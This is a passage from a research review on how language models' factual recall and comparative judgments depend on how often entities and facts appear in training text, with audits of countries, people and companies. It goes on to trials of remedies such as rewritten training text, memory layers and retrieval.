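The models also gave more wrong numbers for larger companies, because they answered with a number more often. Someone who asks about a small company is more likely to get no figure, which does not mislead them. A well-known name can also prompt a model to give a wrong number, so the usual advice to distrust answers about obscure subjects is incomplete.

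Accuracy also rose with the number of people who held a company's shares on the trading app Robinhood, and with the number who opened its filings on the regulator's website. Shah and colleagues tested each of these measures of popularity separately from market value. Large companies attract more investors, so the results do not show that popularity matters beyond size.

Some of the size effect may come from the 10% margin. A large, established company's revenue often changes by less than 10% from one year to the next, so a model can be marked right for giving the previous year's figure. This is less likely with a small company, whose revenue usually varies more.

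Accuracy also varied with the year of the figure. Llama-3 70B was right for 54% of companies when asked about 2017 and 6% when asked about 1995. Company filings have been online since 1995, so public availability is evidently not enough for a model to learn a figure. Older figures may appear in fewer places, since there were far fewer financial websites in 1995 to repeat them.

### What a country's income may stand for

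The correlation between income and accuracy could arise because people write more about richer countries. In Chan and colleagues' counts for the OLMo 2 corpus, China comes first, followed by Germany, France and Brazil. Their order by GDP is the same, but Brazil would come second by population. Four countries are too few to prove much, but the pattern matches TiEBe, where accuracy correlated with GDP and had almost no relationship with population.

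Moayeri and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between a country's GDP and the size of the errors about it. Much of the difference from TiEBe's result may be due to method. They correlated errors with GDP in dollars, so a few very large economies had a large influence, while TiEBe's rank correlation gives every step in the ranking equal weight. They also calculated a separate correlation for each model and statistic before averaging, and errors on a single statistic are noisy. Their strongest correlation was with output per worker, at −0.40.

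A country's income may also be a proxy for the quality of its official statistics. Poor countries often run surveys less frequently, and international organisations fill the gaps with estimates that can disagree. A model that has learned another organisation's figure would be marked wrong against the World Bank's. This may explain part of the gap in WorldBench, but not the gaps in questions about events and news. WorldBench also found that the gap between income groups shrank from 0.15 to 0.02 when one model, Cohere's Command, could search the web. This suggests that the figures were not hard to find, but the search may have led the model to the World Bank's own pages, so the result does not show that different sources agree.

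Another possible cause is that models process a question less well when it contains a name that is rare in English text. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by putting common names from several languages into English questions whose answers did not depend on the person named. Accuracy was about the same whatever the name's origin, so an unfamiliar name does not seem to disrupt recall of other facts. The test did not measure whether facts about the named person are harder to recall, which is what matters in an audit of people.

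Differences in national income, language and reporting rules can explain little of the gap between large and small US-listed companies. The company results therefore make it more likely that the amount of text matters for countries too, although a company's size also affects how predictable its revenue is.

Most of these audits also leave out the countries, people and companies that models probably know least about. TiEBe excludes most African countries because they have too few events on Wikipedia's year pages. Kalhor and Mashhadi included only scholars with a Google Scholar profile and more than 100 citations, and Shah and colleagues included only companies listed on a stock exchange. The range of differences is therefore probably wider than the audits report. The World Bank questions are an exception, because they cover nearly every country.

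None of these audits counted how often the training text mentions each entity or states each fact. Kalhor and Mashhadi used citations as a substitute, and Shah and colleagues had measures of investor attention. The audits of countries and languages only inferred exposure from the pattern of errors. A more direct test would put the same questions to an OLMo model, whose training corpus is open, and compare its accuracy on rich and poor countries with similar numbers of relevant documents. If its answers were still more accurate for the rich countries, something other than the number of documents would have to explain the difference.

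## Comparisons between entities and between groups

Audits of countries, people and companies mostly use questions about one entity at a time, but many everyday questions compare two, such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two countries is safer. A model that lacks the relevant figures can still answer by choosing the better-known entity. One of the two is usually better known, and the tests of OLMo's popularity rankings showed that models can judge fairly well which one it is. Choosing the better-known entity instead of using knowledge of the attribute is called the *popularity cue*.

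### Rivers, mountains and stadiums

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on comparisons that have a true answer. They took ten numerical attributes from Wikidata, including river length, stadium capacity and country population, with up to 1,000 entities for each. They asked about each pair 12 times, using both orders of the names and six wordings, three about which entity is larger and three about which is smaller. Separately, they asked each model for the figures themselves, such as the length of the Danube.

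The models' direct choices often contradicted their own figures. Comparing the two figures a model gave led to the right answer much more often than its direct choice did. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than chance. Larger models chose correctly more often, but not always because they had better figures. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate figures than some much bigger models but chose correctly less often.

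The researchers considered three cues that might explain these choices. One was popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Another was the order of the names in the question. The last was word association, meaning whether a name tends to occur in the same contexts as words like "longest" or words like "shortest".

Such cues are hard to tell apart from knowledge because they often favour the correct answer. Mount Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain, so a model that picks Everest may be relying on its height or only on its fame. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced sample. For each question, they recorded whether the larger entity was also the better known, whether it came first, whether word association favoured it, and whether the model's own figures ranked the pair correctly. These four yes-or-no properties have 16 combinations, and the researchers kept the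 same number of questions from each. In this sample, popularity favours the larger entity half the time, whether or not the model's figures rank the pair correctly.

They then calculated a risk ratio for each property:

risk ratio = accuracy when the property holds / accuracy when it does not.

Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as accurate when the larger entity was also the better known one. At a ratio of 1.2, a model that is right on 50% of pairs in which the smaller entity is better known would be right on 60% of pairs in which the larger one is. The ratio for word association was about 1.05 to 1.15. Order had a larger effect than either, with a ratio of nearly 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, the most extreme case mentioned. For most small and medium-sized models, order also mattered more than having the right figures. In the largest models, having the right figures raised accuracy by a factor of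 about 1.5.

Half of the wordings asked for the smaller entity, so a model that always named the more famous one would have an average ratio close to 1, as its gains and losses would roughly cancel out. The observed ratios were higher, which suggests that models treat fame as a sign of size rather than simply repeating a familiar name.

The effect may be larger for obscure entities. For each attribute, the researchers chose the entities with the most page views, so most pairs consist of two fairly well-known names. Balancing also protects only against the cues the researchers measured.

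### When models use their figures

To see when models follow their figures, Lehmann and colleagues looked at questions on which a model's figures favoured one entity and the cues favoured the other. The largest models tended to follow their figures when the two figures were far apart, and the cues when their figures were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. Relying on the cues in those cases is sensible, since fame and size go together outside a balanced sample. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern and followed the cues even when their figures were good.

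This may explain why larger models make better comparisons even though they do not always know more. It also means a model can give accurate populations for two cities and then name the wrong one as larger.

With thinking switched on, three Qwen3 models chose correctly 5 to 9 percentage points more often, and their choices matched their figures more often by about the same amount. This gain is smaller than one might expect, because a model that recalled both numbers and compared them would almost always choose in line with its figures. In a sample of the intermediate text that the researchers read, the models often chose an answer first and then produced figures to justify it. These figures sometimes differed from those the same model gave when asked directly.

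The researchers allowed only 1,024 tokens of thinking, and some replies reached that limit before giving an answer. Current frontier models are much larger and can think for longer, so these results are a poor guide to how often frontier models make such mistakes.

### How the popularity cue arises in training

Chan and colleagues tracked how models make the same kind of comparison over the course of training. Their main example is "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" The OLMo 2 corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, but Brazil has about 15 times the area. A model that picks either the more frequent name or the one listed first answers France, and only a model that uses the areas answers Brazil.

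How often a country is mentioned is generally a useful clue to its size. The logarithm of the number of mentions has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of area, so a model that has learned little else will do better than chance at picking the larger of two countries if it names the one mentioned more often in its training data.

The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on text from the OLMo 2 corpus. Models this small do not learn the comparisons from ordinary text, so the researchers added sentences that state which of two countries is larger. At many points in training, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from how often each name had appeared in training so far, the order of the names, and the true values. They then removed each of these factors in turn to see which one the choices mainly followed, judging by how much worse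 the predictions became.

In every run, the choices first followed frequency. This phase peaked at around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, regardless of how many comparison sentences the text contained. The later choices did depend on that number.

| Comparison sentences as a share of the text | What choices followed after the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| None | Order, until the end of training |
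| 0.01% | Order, until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Order, then true values from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | True values, within the first 1,000 steps |

To test whether unequal mentions cause the early frequency phase, the researchers selected text in which every country appeared about equally often. The phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the comparison sentences also mentioned every country equally often. The models then also learned the true comparisons sooner. Models trained on the natural, unequal text were still slightly influenced by frequency late in training, when they were more accurate on pairs in which the more frequent name was the right answer.

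This experiment is good evidence that frequency has a causal effect, because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves. But evening out the counts also changes the subjects covered, since it means dropping pages about American politics and adding pages about, for example, fruit in Madagascar. Some of the effect may come from that change.

The larger OLMo 2 models went through the same phases in the same order. On country areas, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions never progressed beyond choosing by position, so swapping the two names in the question may reverse their answers. The 13-billion-parameter version began to follow the true areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so after about 400 billion tokens.

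For the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers used nine comparisons, asking each once for the larger value and once for the smaller. In the first saved version of the model, frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of the 18 cases. Eight of these asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. So early in training, the model seems to name the more familiar entity whatever the question. The finished models that Lehmann and colleagues tested appear to use fame more selectively.

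Nobody has retrained the large OLMo models on text that mentions entities equally often. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, at this scale, they can show only that the phases occur, not that unequal mentions cause them.

### Popular wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions also make a model compare the entities offered as answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed only the wrong options in each question. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers chose three according to Wikipedia page views. The table shows accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts.

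| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the answer | All less popular than the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a different result, from questions where all the wrong options were popular. There, correctness had a correlation as strong as −0.89 with the popularity of the chosen option. But the design largely guarantees this, because if every wrong option is more popular than the right one, every mistake means choosing a more popular option. Even a model that guessed at random would show a strong negative correlation.

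Accuracy is a fairer measure. The four small models' accuracy hardly changed, or even improved, when the wrong options were popular instead of obscure. The researchers suggest that some famous names are so unrelated to the question that a model can easily rule them out, which could hide a tendency to choose famous names. The two frontier models lost 6 to 7 points. They were about 1.15 times as accurate with obscure wrong options as with popular ones, which is close to the popularity effect that Lehmann and colleagues found using a different method.

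In another version, the correct option was "None of the above". Models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. The two obscure names shared the other 55%, or about 27% each, so models chose the most popular name only about 1.2 times as often as an obscure one. Their avoidance of "None of the above" was a larger problem than their preference for the most popular name.

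The researchers also retested five open models on questions that the models had answered correctly without any options. When the questions included popular wrong options, the models scored only 52%. Repeating the test with random wrong options would show whether the errors came from the popularity of the options or from the multiple-choice format.

### Answers that ignore part of the question

A famous entity can also displace the right answer when the question does not mention that entity. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain this as competition between two patterns. Text about North Korea mentions its ruler so often that the word "singer" loses its influence on the answer. They call this effect *knowledge overshadowing*.

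To measure it, they trained models on statements made of random tokens. Pairs of statements shared most of their wording but differed in one part, which determined how each should end. One type of statement appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then checked how often a model gave the common ending to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that ending to the common prompt, where it was correct. This relative error rate followed

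*R* = α · log(*P*/*P*_c),

where *P* is the ratio of the two frequencies and α and *P*_c are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in the imbalance therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. All the training statements were true, so false text cannot explain the errors. Errors also became more common when the part that set the rare statement apart made up less of the prompt. In the North Korean question, it is a single word out of seven.

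The error rate also rose with model size, which seems odd because larger models store rarer facts. This is weak evidence that frontier models are more prone to overshadowing than smaller ones, because the training text was small and artificial and the comparison mixed models from several families with different designs.

### Two groups with the same record

Questions about groups depend on many facts, and a model may recall a larger share of them for one group than for another. In an invented example, two provinces each had 100 factory accidents in ten years. In both, 20 accidents injured ten workers each, 80 injured one worker each, and safety violations caused 30 of the 100. The press covers province A closely and province B rarely, so a model recalls 80 of the accidents in A and 30 of those in B.

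| What the model does | Province A | Province B | Truth for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the accidents it recalls | 80 | 30 | 100 |
| Averages the injuries per accident it recalls | 3.25 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Estimates the share due to violations, filling gaps with a stereotype | 36% | 51% | 30% |

Counting makes A look 2.7 times as dangerous as B.

Averaging has the opposite effect if the model recalls the worst accidents first. Suppose it recalls all 20 large accidents in each province, because those get the most coverage. In A it also recalls 60 small ones, for a total of 260 injuries in 80 accidents. In B it recalls only ten small ones, for a total of 210 injuries in 30 accidents. B's accidents then look more than twice as severe as A's. If the model recalled a random sample of accidents, the average would be right, apart from chance.

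For the last row, suppose that the causes of the recalled accidents are typical. The model then knows of violations in 24 of 80 cases in A and 9 of 30 in B, which is the correct 30% in both. It fills in the rest with a stereotype about the whole region, that violations cause 60% of accidents. This adds 12 of the 20 missing cases in A and 42 of the 70 in B. If the model recalls a share *r* of the accidents, its estimate is

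*r* × 30% + (1 − *r*) × 60%.

The same stereotype therefore distorts the estimate more for the province the model knows less about. Filling gaps can be reasonable. Statisticians do it deliberately, and both estimates would have been correct if the assumed figure had been 30%.

A model asked which province is more dangerous may not explicitly do any of these things. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, many models failed to use even two figures that they could give when asked. A model could instead answer from its general associations with each province, which combine the number of reports, the kinds of accident reported and the province's reputation.

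Human-rights researchers have faced the counting problem for years. In 2013, the political scientists Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink argued that better monitoring leads to more recorded abuses, so a country's score can get worse even if its government behaves no worse. In 2014, Christopher Fariss estimated how the standard behind such scores had become stricter over time. After he allowed for that change, government violence against people appeared to have declined, whereas the usual scores had shown little improvement. His result depends on assumptions about how the standard changed, and other political scientists have disputed it. A language model trained on human-rights reports would have the same problem, because closely monitored countries account for more of the recorded abuses.

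### Twenty million comparisons of places

Coverage made province A look worse in the count, but being well documented can also make a place look better. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT, 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" A separate instruction required the model to choose one and reply with only its name. The 311 comparisons included safety, bread, intelligence and smell. The places were 197 countries and territories, states in Brazil and the US, cities in the UK and the US, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

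The researchers asked the model about every pair of places in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose it neither time. If the answer changed with the order, neither score changed. Country scores could therefore range from −196 to 196. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions about traits such as stupidity or laziness, and least common for questions about safety, political stability and similar topics.

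When the question was where people are smarter, every high-income country was in the top group, most African countries were in the lowest, and Chad ranked last. Kerche and colleagues point to similar results in an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), which found that models rated the people of richer areas as more likeable, attractive and intelligent.

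Wealth does not explain every ranking. Iran came first for poetry, and Nigeria scored highly for music. Kerche and colleagues think Iran ranks first because poets such as Rumi and Hafez are famous in the West, even though the training text probably contains little Persian. If so, a place's ranking depends on how often text links it to the quality in question, just as a model's recall of a fact depends more on how often text states that fact than on how often it mentions the entity.

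Western Sahara came last for musicians, although it has a guitar tradition. The researchers conclude that the model treats a lack of text as a lack of musicians. The scoring makes this plausible. The model's choice between two places with no musical reputation in the training text would often depend on the order of the names, in which case neither would score. But an undocumented place would lose every time to places that do have a reputation, and end up at the bottom of the ranking.

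The audit is strong evidence that the rankings follow regional patterns, but it cannot confirm this explanation for them, because the researchers did not count how often any training text mentions these places. They describe five overlapping kinds of bias, including relying on text that is easy to collect and using something measurable, such as start-up funding, in place of something vague, such as entrepreneurial spirit. They identified these types by studying the maps and did not test them against income or other statistics, so the audit is only weak evidence of the reasons for the patterns.

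The scores may also exaggerate how strongly the model favours one place over another. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1 to make replies consistent. This raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power. Suppose a model gives Finland a probability of 60% and Chad 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The setting changes those odds to about 58 to 1. The model then picks Finland almost every time, as it would if Finland's original probability were 99%.

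### What a forced choice measures

OpenAI objected to the audit in a statement quoted in Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), saying that forced choices and older models do not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* made a similar objection to an earlier test of political opinions. ChatGPT mostly refused to give its opinions when asked directly, but it gave a direct answer about 80% of the time when it had to pick from a list.

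A more basic problem is that there is no agreed answer to who is "smarter". Chad's place at the bottom shows which words the model associates with Chad. The error rates by country instead measure how many facts the model can recall, and a model could recall Chad's rivers, ministers and exports perfectly and still rank it last.

Kerche and colleagues reply that they wanted questions without a ready-made ranking, because a model can copy a published ranking without revealing its own associations. They also argue that people do send such questions to ChatGPT. They concede that forcing a choice removes nuance and hides some of what developers have done to reduce bias. In the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, Mark Graham, one of the researchers, argues that if a model repeatedly attaches negative labels to a place, those labels can spread and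 shape how people see it, even when they rest on partial or outdated information. This is a good reason to study associations, but they still do not measure knowledge, and Graham's argument does not establish how often they affect ordinary, open-ended answers.

The University of Oxford adds that the patterns were similar for questions that seem more objective, such as which country is safer. But some rich countries are safer than some poor ones, so we can't tell how much of the pattern is error without comparing the rankings to crime or accident figures.

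The results for American cities suggest that some of the scores may not reflect stable associations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are annoying, but we have the best sandwiches and iconic branding* (2026), Philadelphia scored 77 for having more discrimination than other cities and −33 for having less. A stable association would produce scores of about the same size with opposite signs. Ties and refusals could explain the difference in size, but so could a tendency to name Philadelphia regardless of the question, as the popularity cue would predict.

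### Requests from poorer countries

When forced to choose, language models sometimes favour poorer places over richer ones. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told five models to act as a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or their own CV with only one of two people. One person was from the Global North and the other from the Global South, which in this study included mostly poorer countries but also Qatar and Singapore. The researchers tested 2,560 pairs of countries, each in both orders.

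| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimate for two countries with equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that averages the two orders differently, so small differences between the columns mean little.

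The three large models mostly responded to income. If one Global South country was ten times as rich as another, the odds that they chose the richer country's researcher were nine to ten times lower. When the Global South country was richer than the Global North country, they chose its researcher in only 38 to 44% of cases. The two small models favoured the Global North whatever the incomes were.

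Order again had a large effect on the small models. Llama chose the person from the Global North 95% of the time when that person came first, and the person from the Global South 55% of the time when the order was reversed.

The same association between a country's name and poverty could explain both these results and the seemingly contradictory ones from the Oxford audit, in which a close relative of GPT-4o ranked most African countries near the bottom for intelligence. Poverty counts against a country when the question is where people are smarter, and in its favour when the question is who needs an article more. The large models' stated reasons often mentioned limited resources and barriers to access, while the small models' mentioned strong academic traditions and established networks. The models wrote these reasons after naming their choice, so the reasons may not describe what produced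 it.

AlDahoul and colleagues could not tell what reversed the preference, because the large models differ from the small ones in training text and later training as well as in size. In a pilot, they gave each model one request at a time, and all five models approved every request, whatever the country. A model that answers emails one by one might therefore treat researchers from Ethiopia and Sweden alike, and show a preference only when it has to choose between them.

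## Trials of remedies: rewriting text, adding storage, searching and declining to answer

A model may get an obscure fact wrong because its training text states the fact too rarely, because it uses its limited capacity for other text, or because no text states the fact at all. Developers can restate the fact more often in the training text, give the model more capacity, or let it search for documents. If none of these works, they can train it to decline to answer. Researchers have tried all four remedies, but mostly on entities that have a Wikipedia article.

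### Restating facts in fewer words

If a model learns a fact only when it appears in the training text more often than some threshold, a developer can repeat the fact more often in the same amount of text by stating it more briefly. Gu and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and ten paraphrases of each. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mix of web text and these biographies, with the biographies making up 10%. They then added short lines that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation, keeping the biographies and lines together at 10% of the mix. The model learned four times as many facts when the lines contained a tenth as many tokens as the biographies, and 20 times as many when they contained three-tenths as many.

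A biography in this dataset averages about 150 tokens. If a short line takes 15 tokens, ten lines fit in the space of one biography, so even a few lines roughly double how often each birth date appears. Doubling the frequency can more than double what a model learns, because many facts that were just below the threshold then cross it.

A twentyfold gain is possible only if the model knew at most 5% of the facts to begin with. The lines also take space from the full biographies, which shrink by 23% in the version with the largest gain. Facts that the lines omit, such as where a person studied, therefore become rarer and may fall below the threshold.

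Gu and colleagues also raised frequencies by discarding data. They trained a model from scratch on web text and biographies of 1.28 million invented people. The model learned almost nothing about these people, even when the biographies made up 30% of the text and its general abilities had begun to decline. The researchers then kept a random subset of the people and repeated their biographies more often. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that the model learned nothing about the people they discarded.

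| Share of people kept | Correct answers about everyone | Correct answers about people kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% | 94% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | 71% |
| 62.5% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

When the data covers only a quarter of the people, each biography appears four times as often, which puts nearly all of their facts above the threshold. When Gu and colleagues kept half of the Wikipedia biography data, the model learned four times as many facts, but it could not learn about anyone in the discarded half. They chose which half to keep at random, but a developer who kept the most viewed articles would widen the gap between famous and obscure people. A model large enough to learn all the biographies would lose knowledge if any were discarded.

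### Study text written by a model

Short lines cover only a few attributes. In a method called Active Reading, a language model instead writes varied study material about a whole document. The model first proposes ways to study the document, such as putting events on a timeline or writing a quiz, then carries out each one separately. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on this material in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They tested it on 3,449 obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and on facts from companies' financial filings.

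| Text used for further training | Wikipedia questions | Facts from filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 4% |
| The documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading | 66% | 61% |
| None, but with the document supplied at the test | 66% | 85% |

The three kinds of rewritten text each contained about 4 billion words, so the amount of text cannot explain the differences between them. Missing answers cannot explain them either, since each kind contained the answers to most of the questions, and the question-and-answer text contained slightly more of them than Active Reading did. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because the Active Reading texts overlapped less in wording. This fits the experiments with invented people, in which models could hardly use facts they had seen only in identical copies. The small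 model learned slightly less from text written by a more capable 70-billion-parameter model (62%) than from text it had written itself.

Lin and colleagues did not test EntiGraph, an earlier method in which a model writes about the connections between entities in a document. Its developers had found that models learned fewer facts from this text than from questions and answers, but that what they learned generalised better.

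Financial filings present many of their figures in tables, as does the survey report behind the Nigerian questions. The same method might therefore teach a model Nigeria's health statistics, if the obstacle is that training text rarely states them in prose.

The model scored 66% after training on material covering only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers added 15 times as many other articles, still less than 2% of the encyclopedia, the model's recall of the original articles fell substantially. They restored it by making larger adjustments to the weights at each step and mixing in much more ordinary web text. They could not explain why web text helped the model learn facts that the text did not contain.

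Applying Active Reading to all six million articles produced a trillion tokens, an average of about 170,000 per article. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. On TriviaQA, whose facts are mostly better documented, the gain was only 4 points, from 64% to 68%. Active Reading therefore seems to help most with facts that ordinary training text rarely states. It also takes a lot of computation, since the extra training used 8 trillion tokens, more than half of the 15 trillion used to train the original model.

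Rewriting text could help with facts that appear once, far down an obscure article, such as the founding year of a small town. It does not help with facts about a village mayor who has no article, because a model cannot restate information that its source leaves out.

### More room for facts

A larger model can store rarer facts, but an ordinary network uses all its weights for every token, so each added weight increases the computation needed for every answer. Memory layers avoid most of this increase. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced some of a network's layers with a table of up to 64 million pairs of keys and values. For each token, the network computes a query, finds the few keys that match it best and adds up only their values.

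Adding about 800 million memory parameters to a 134-million-parameter model raised its TriviaQA score from 8 to 19 out of 100. A model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters and 128 billion memory parameters performed nearly as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times as much computation. These tests mostly ask about well-documented facts, so they are weak evidence that memory layers help with rare ones.

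A later design also tries to stop common text from overwriting rare facts. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536 groups at the finest level. They gave each group at the upper levels its own block of weights. When the model reads a document or a question, software picks the closest group at each of these levels and attaches its block to the network. Training on a page about football therefore does not change the chemistry blocks.

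The researchers tested the design on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct number for 17% of the elements that its training text mentioned least. With memory blocks that added about 10% to its size for each question, it gave the correct number for 83%. The version with memory had also trained on more text, which may account for some of the gain. But when they cut off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the memory in a smaller model, its accuracy over all the elements fell from 70% to 20%, so the blocks held much of this knowledge.

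But lack of room cannot have been the main problem, because Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, already gave 97% of the atomic numbers correctly, and adding memory blocks to it made no difference. The blocks probably helped the other model by keeping later updates from overwriting what it had learned. The elements are also an easy case because there are only about 120 of them and they all fit into one topic. Obscure people are spread over thousands of topics, and many may share a block with far more prominent people. Pouransari and colleagues studied only English, but much of the text about some countries is in other languages.

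On a broader set of knowledge tests, the same 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 54.9% with the matching blocks and 51.3% with a general-purpose block of the same size. This 3.6-point gap is a better estimate of what the topic-based memory adds, because both versions had the same extra training.

### Looking up names in a table

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has developed Engram, a memory that responds to the exact wording of the text (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). At each position, software takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignores differences such as capital letters, and uses a fixed formula to convert each sequence into row numbers in large tables. The rows contain values that the model learned in training. A gate then compares these values with the network's representation of the context and lets them through if they fit. In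 one example, the gate opened at the end of "Alexander the Great". An ordinary network needs several layers to combine these words into one name.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models of equal size, trained on the same text. The ordinary model consisted largely of "experts", which are blocks of weights, and only a few of them process each token. In the second model, a table with 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the experts. A third model was larger because it had a bigger table.

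| Test | Ordinary model | With table, same size | With larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (many obscure entities) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| TriviaQA (mostly well-documented facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

At equal size, a model with the table scored 5 points higher on reasoning than one without it, but almost no higher on PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure entities. When the researchers switched the table off in a trained model, its scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at or above 81% of theirs. They conclude that the model stores facts mainly in the table. This is compatible with the PopQA result, because a model can move its facts into a table without learning more of them. Switching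 off a part the model relies on may also lower its scores for reasons other than the loss of stored facts.

The design does little for names that seldom appear in the training text. Training updates a name's rows only when the name appears, so an obscure name's rows get few updates. Different token sequences can also share a row, although each sequence length has several tables and two names are unlikely to share a row in all of them. Long names may also be at a disadvantage. Tokenizers tend to split names that were rare in the text they were built from into many tokens, and a three-token lookup would cover only the end of such a name.

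Commercial developers have nevertheless adopted such tables. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models that use one, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) compares how DeepSeek and Qwen models implement the idea. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model with 552 billion ordinary parameters and another 196 billion in its Engram table. Before further training, the model scored 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 30.1% for a predecessor with 284 billion parameters and 55.2% for one with 1.6 trillion.

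A straight line through the two predecessors' scores, plotted against size on a logarithmic scale, predicts about 40% for a model with 552 billion parameters and 44% for one with 748 billion, the new model's total. The actual score falls between them, so table parameters seem to help with obscure facts no more than ordinary parameters do. The comparison is rough because the training text also changed. The new model matched the larger predecessor on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, but trailed it by 13 points on obscure facts. Better design and data can apparently make up for smaller size more easily on exam questions than on obscure facts.

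### Searching for documents

With retrieval, a model does not need to have stored a fact. It may have to see a fact hundreds of times in training to learn it, but retrieval requires only one document that states it.

In early trials, giving models relevant text helped most with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage known to contain the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, and the usual pattern reversed, with the models doing best on facts that had the fewest relevant documents. Questions about rare facts are probably simpler once the model has the right passage. In a more realistic test, the researchers ranked passages with BM25, a method that scores them by the words they share with the question, and gave the models the top three. This improved accuracy at every level of rarity, especially for the rarest facts. But BM25 was slightly better at finding passages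 for facts that many documents covered.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that a model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one retrieved paragraph, beat the strongest GPT-3 model on PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions. On popular entities, retrieval could make large models worse, because a misleading paragraph sometimes led them to give a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly without it. The researchers then had the software search only when an entity's page views fell below a chosen level, which improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. But the software searched Wikipedia, which has a page for every entity in PopQA. Searching Wikipedia made models less accurate on the local news claims that Coelho and colleagues tested.

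A model may also have the right document and still fail to answer the question. Given the right Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of Lin and colleagues' questions, while a 70-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions answered 91%. Retrieval also helps less when the sources are poor. Pouransari and colleagues found that their 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% on knowledge tests without retrieval, 46.1% when it searched its own web training text and 49.2% when it searched Wikipedia. With memory blocks instead of retrieval, it scored 52.4%. They used a basic form of retrieval with models that had not learned to follow instructions, so current products probably gain much more from searching.

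### Documents that search software misses

Modern search software often compares meanings instead of words. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such software consistently misses certain entities. They took a random sample of seven million Wikidata entities and kept those with an English Wikipedia page.

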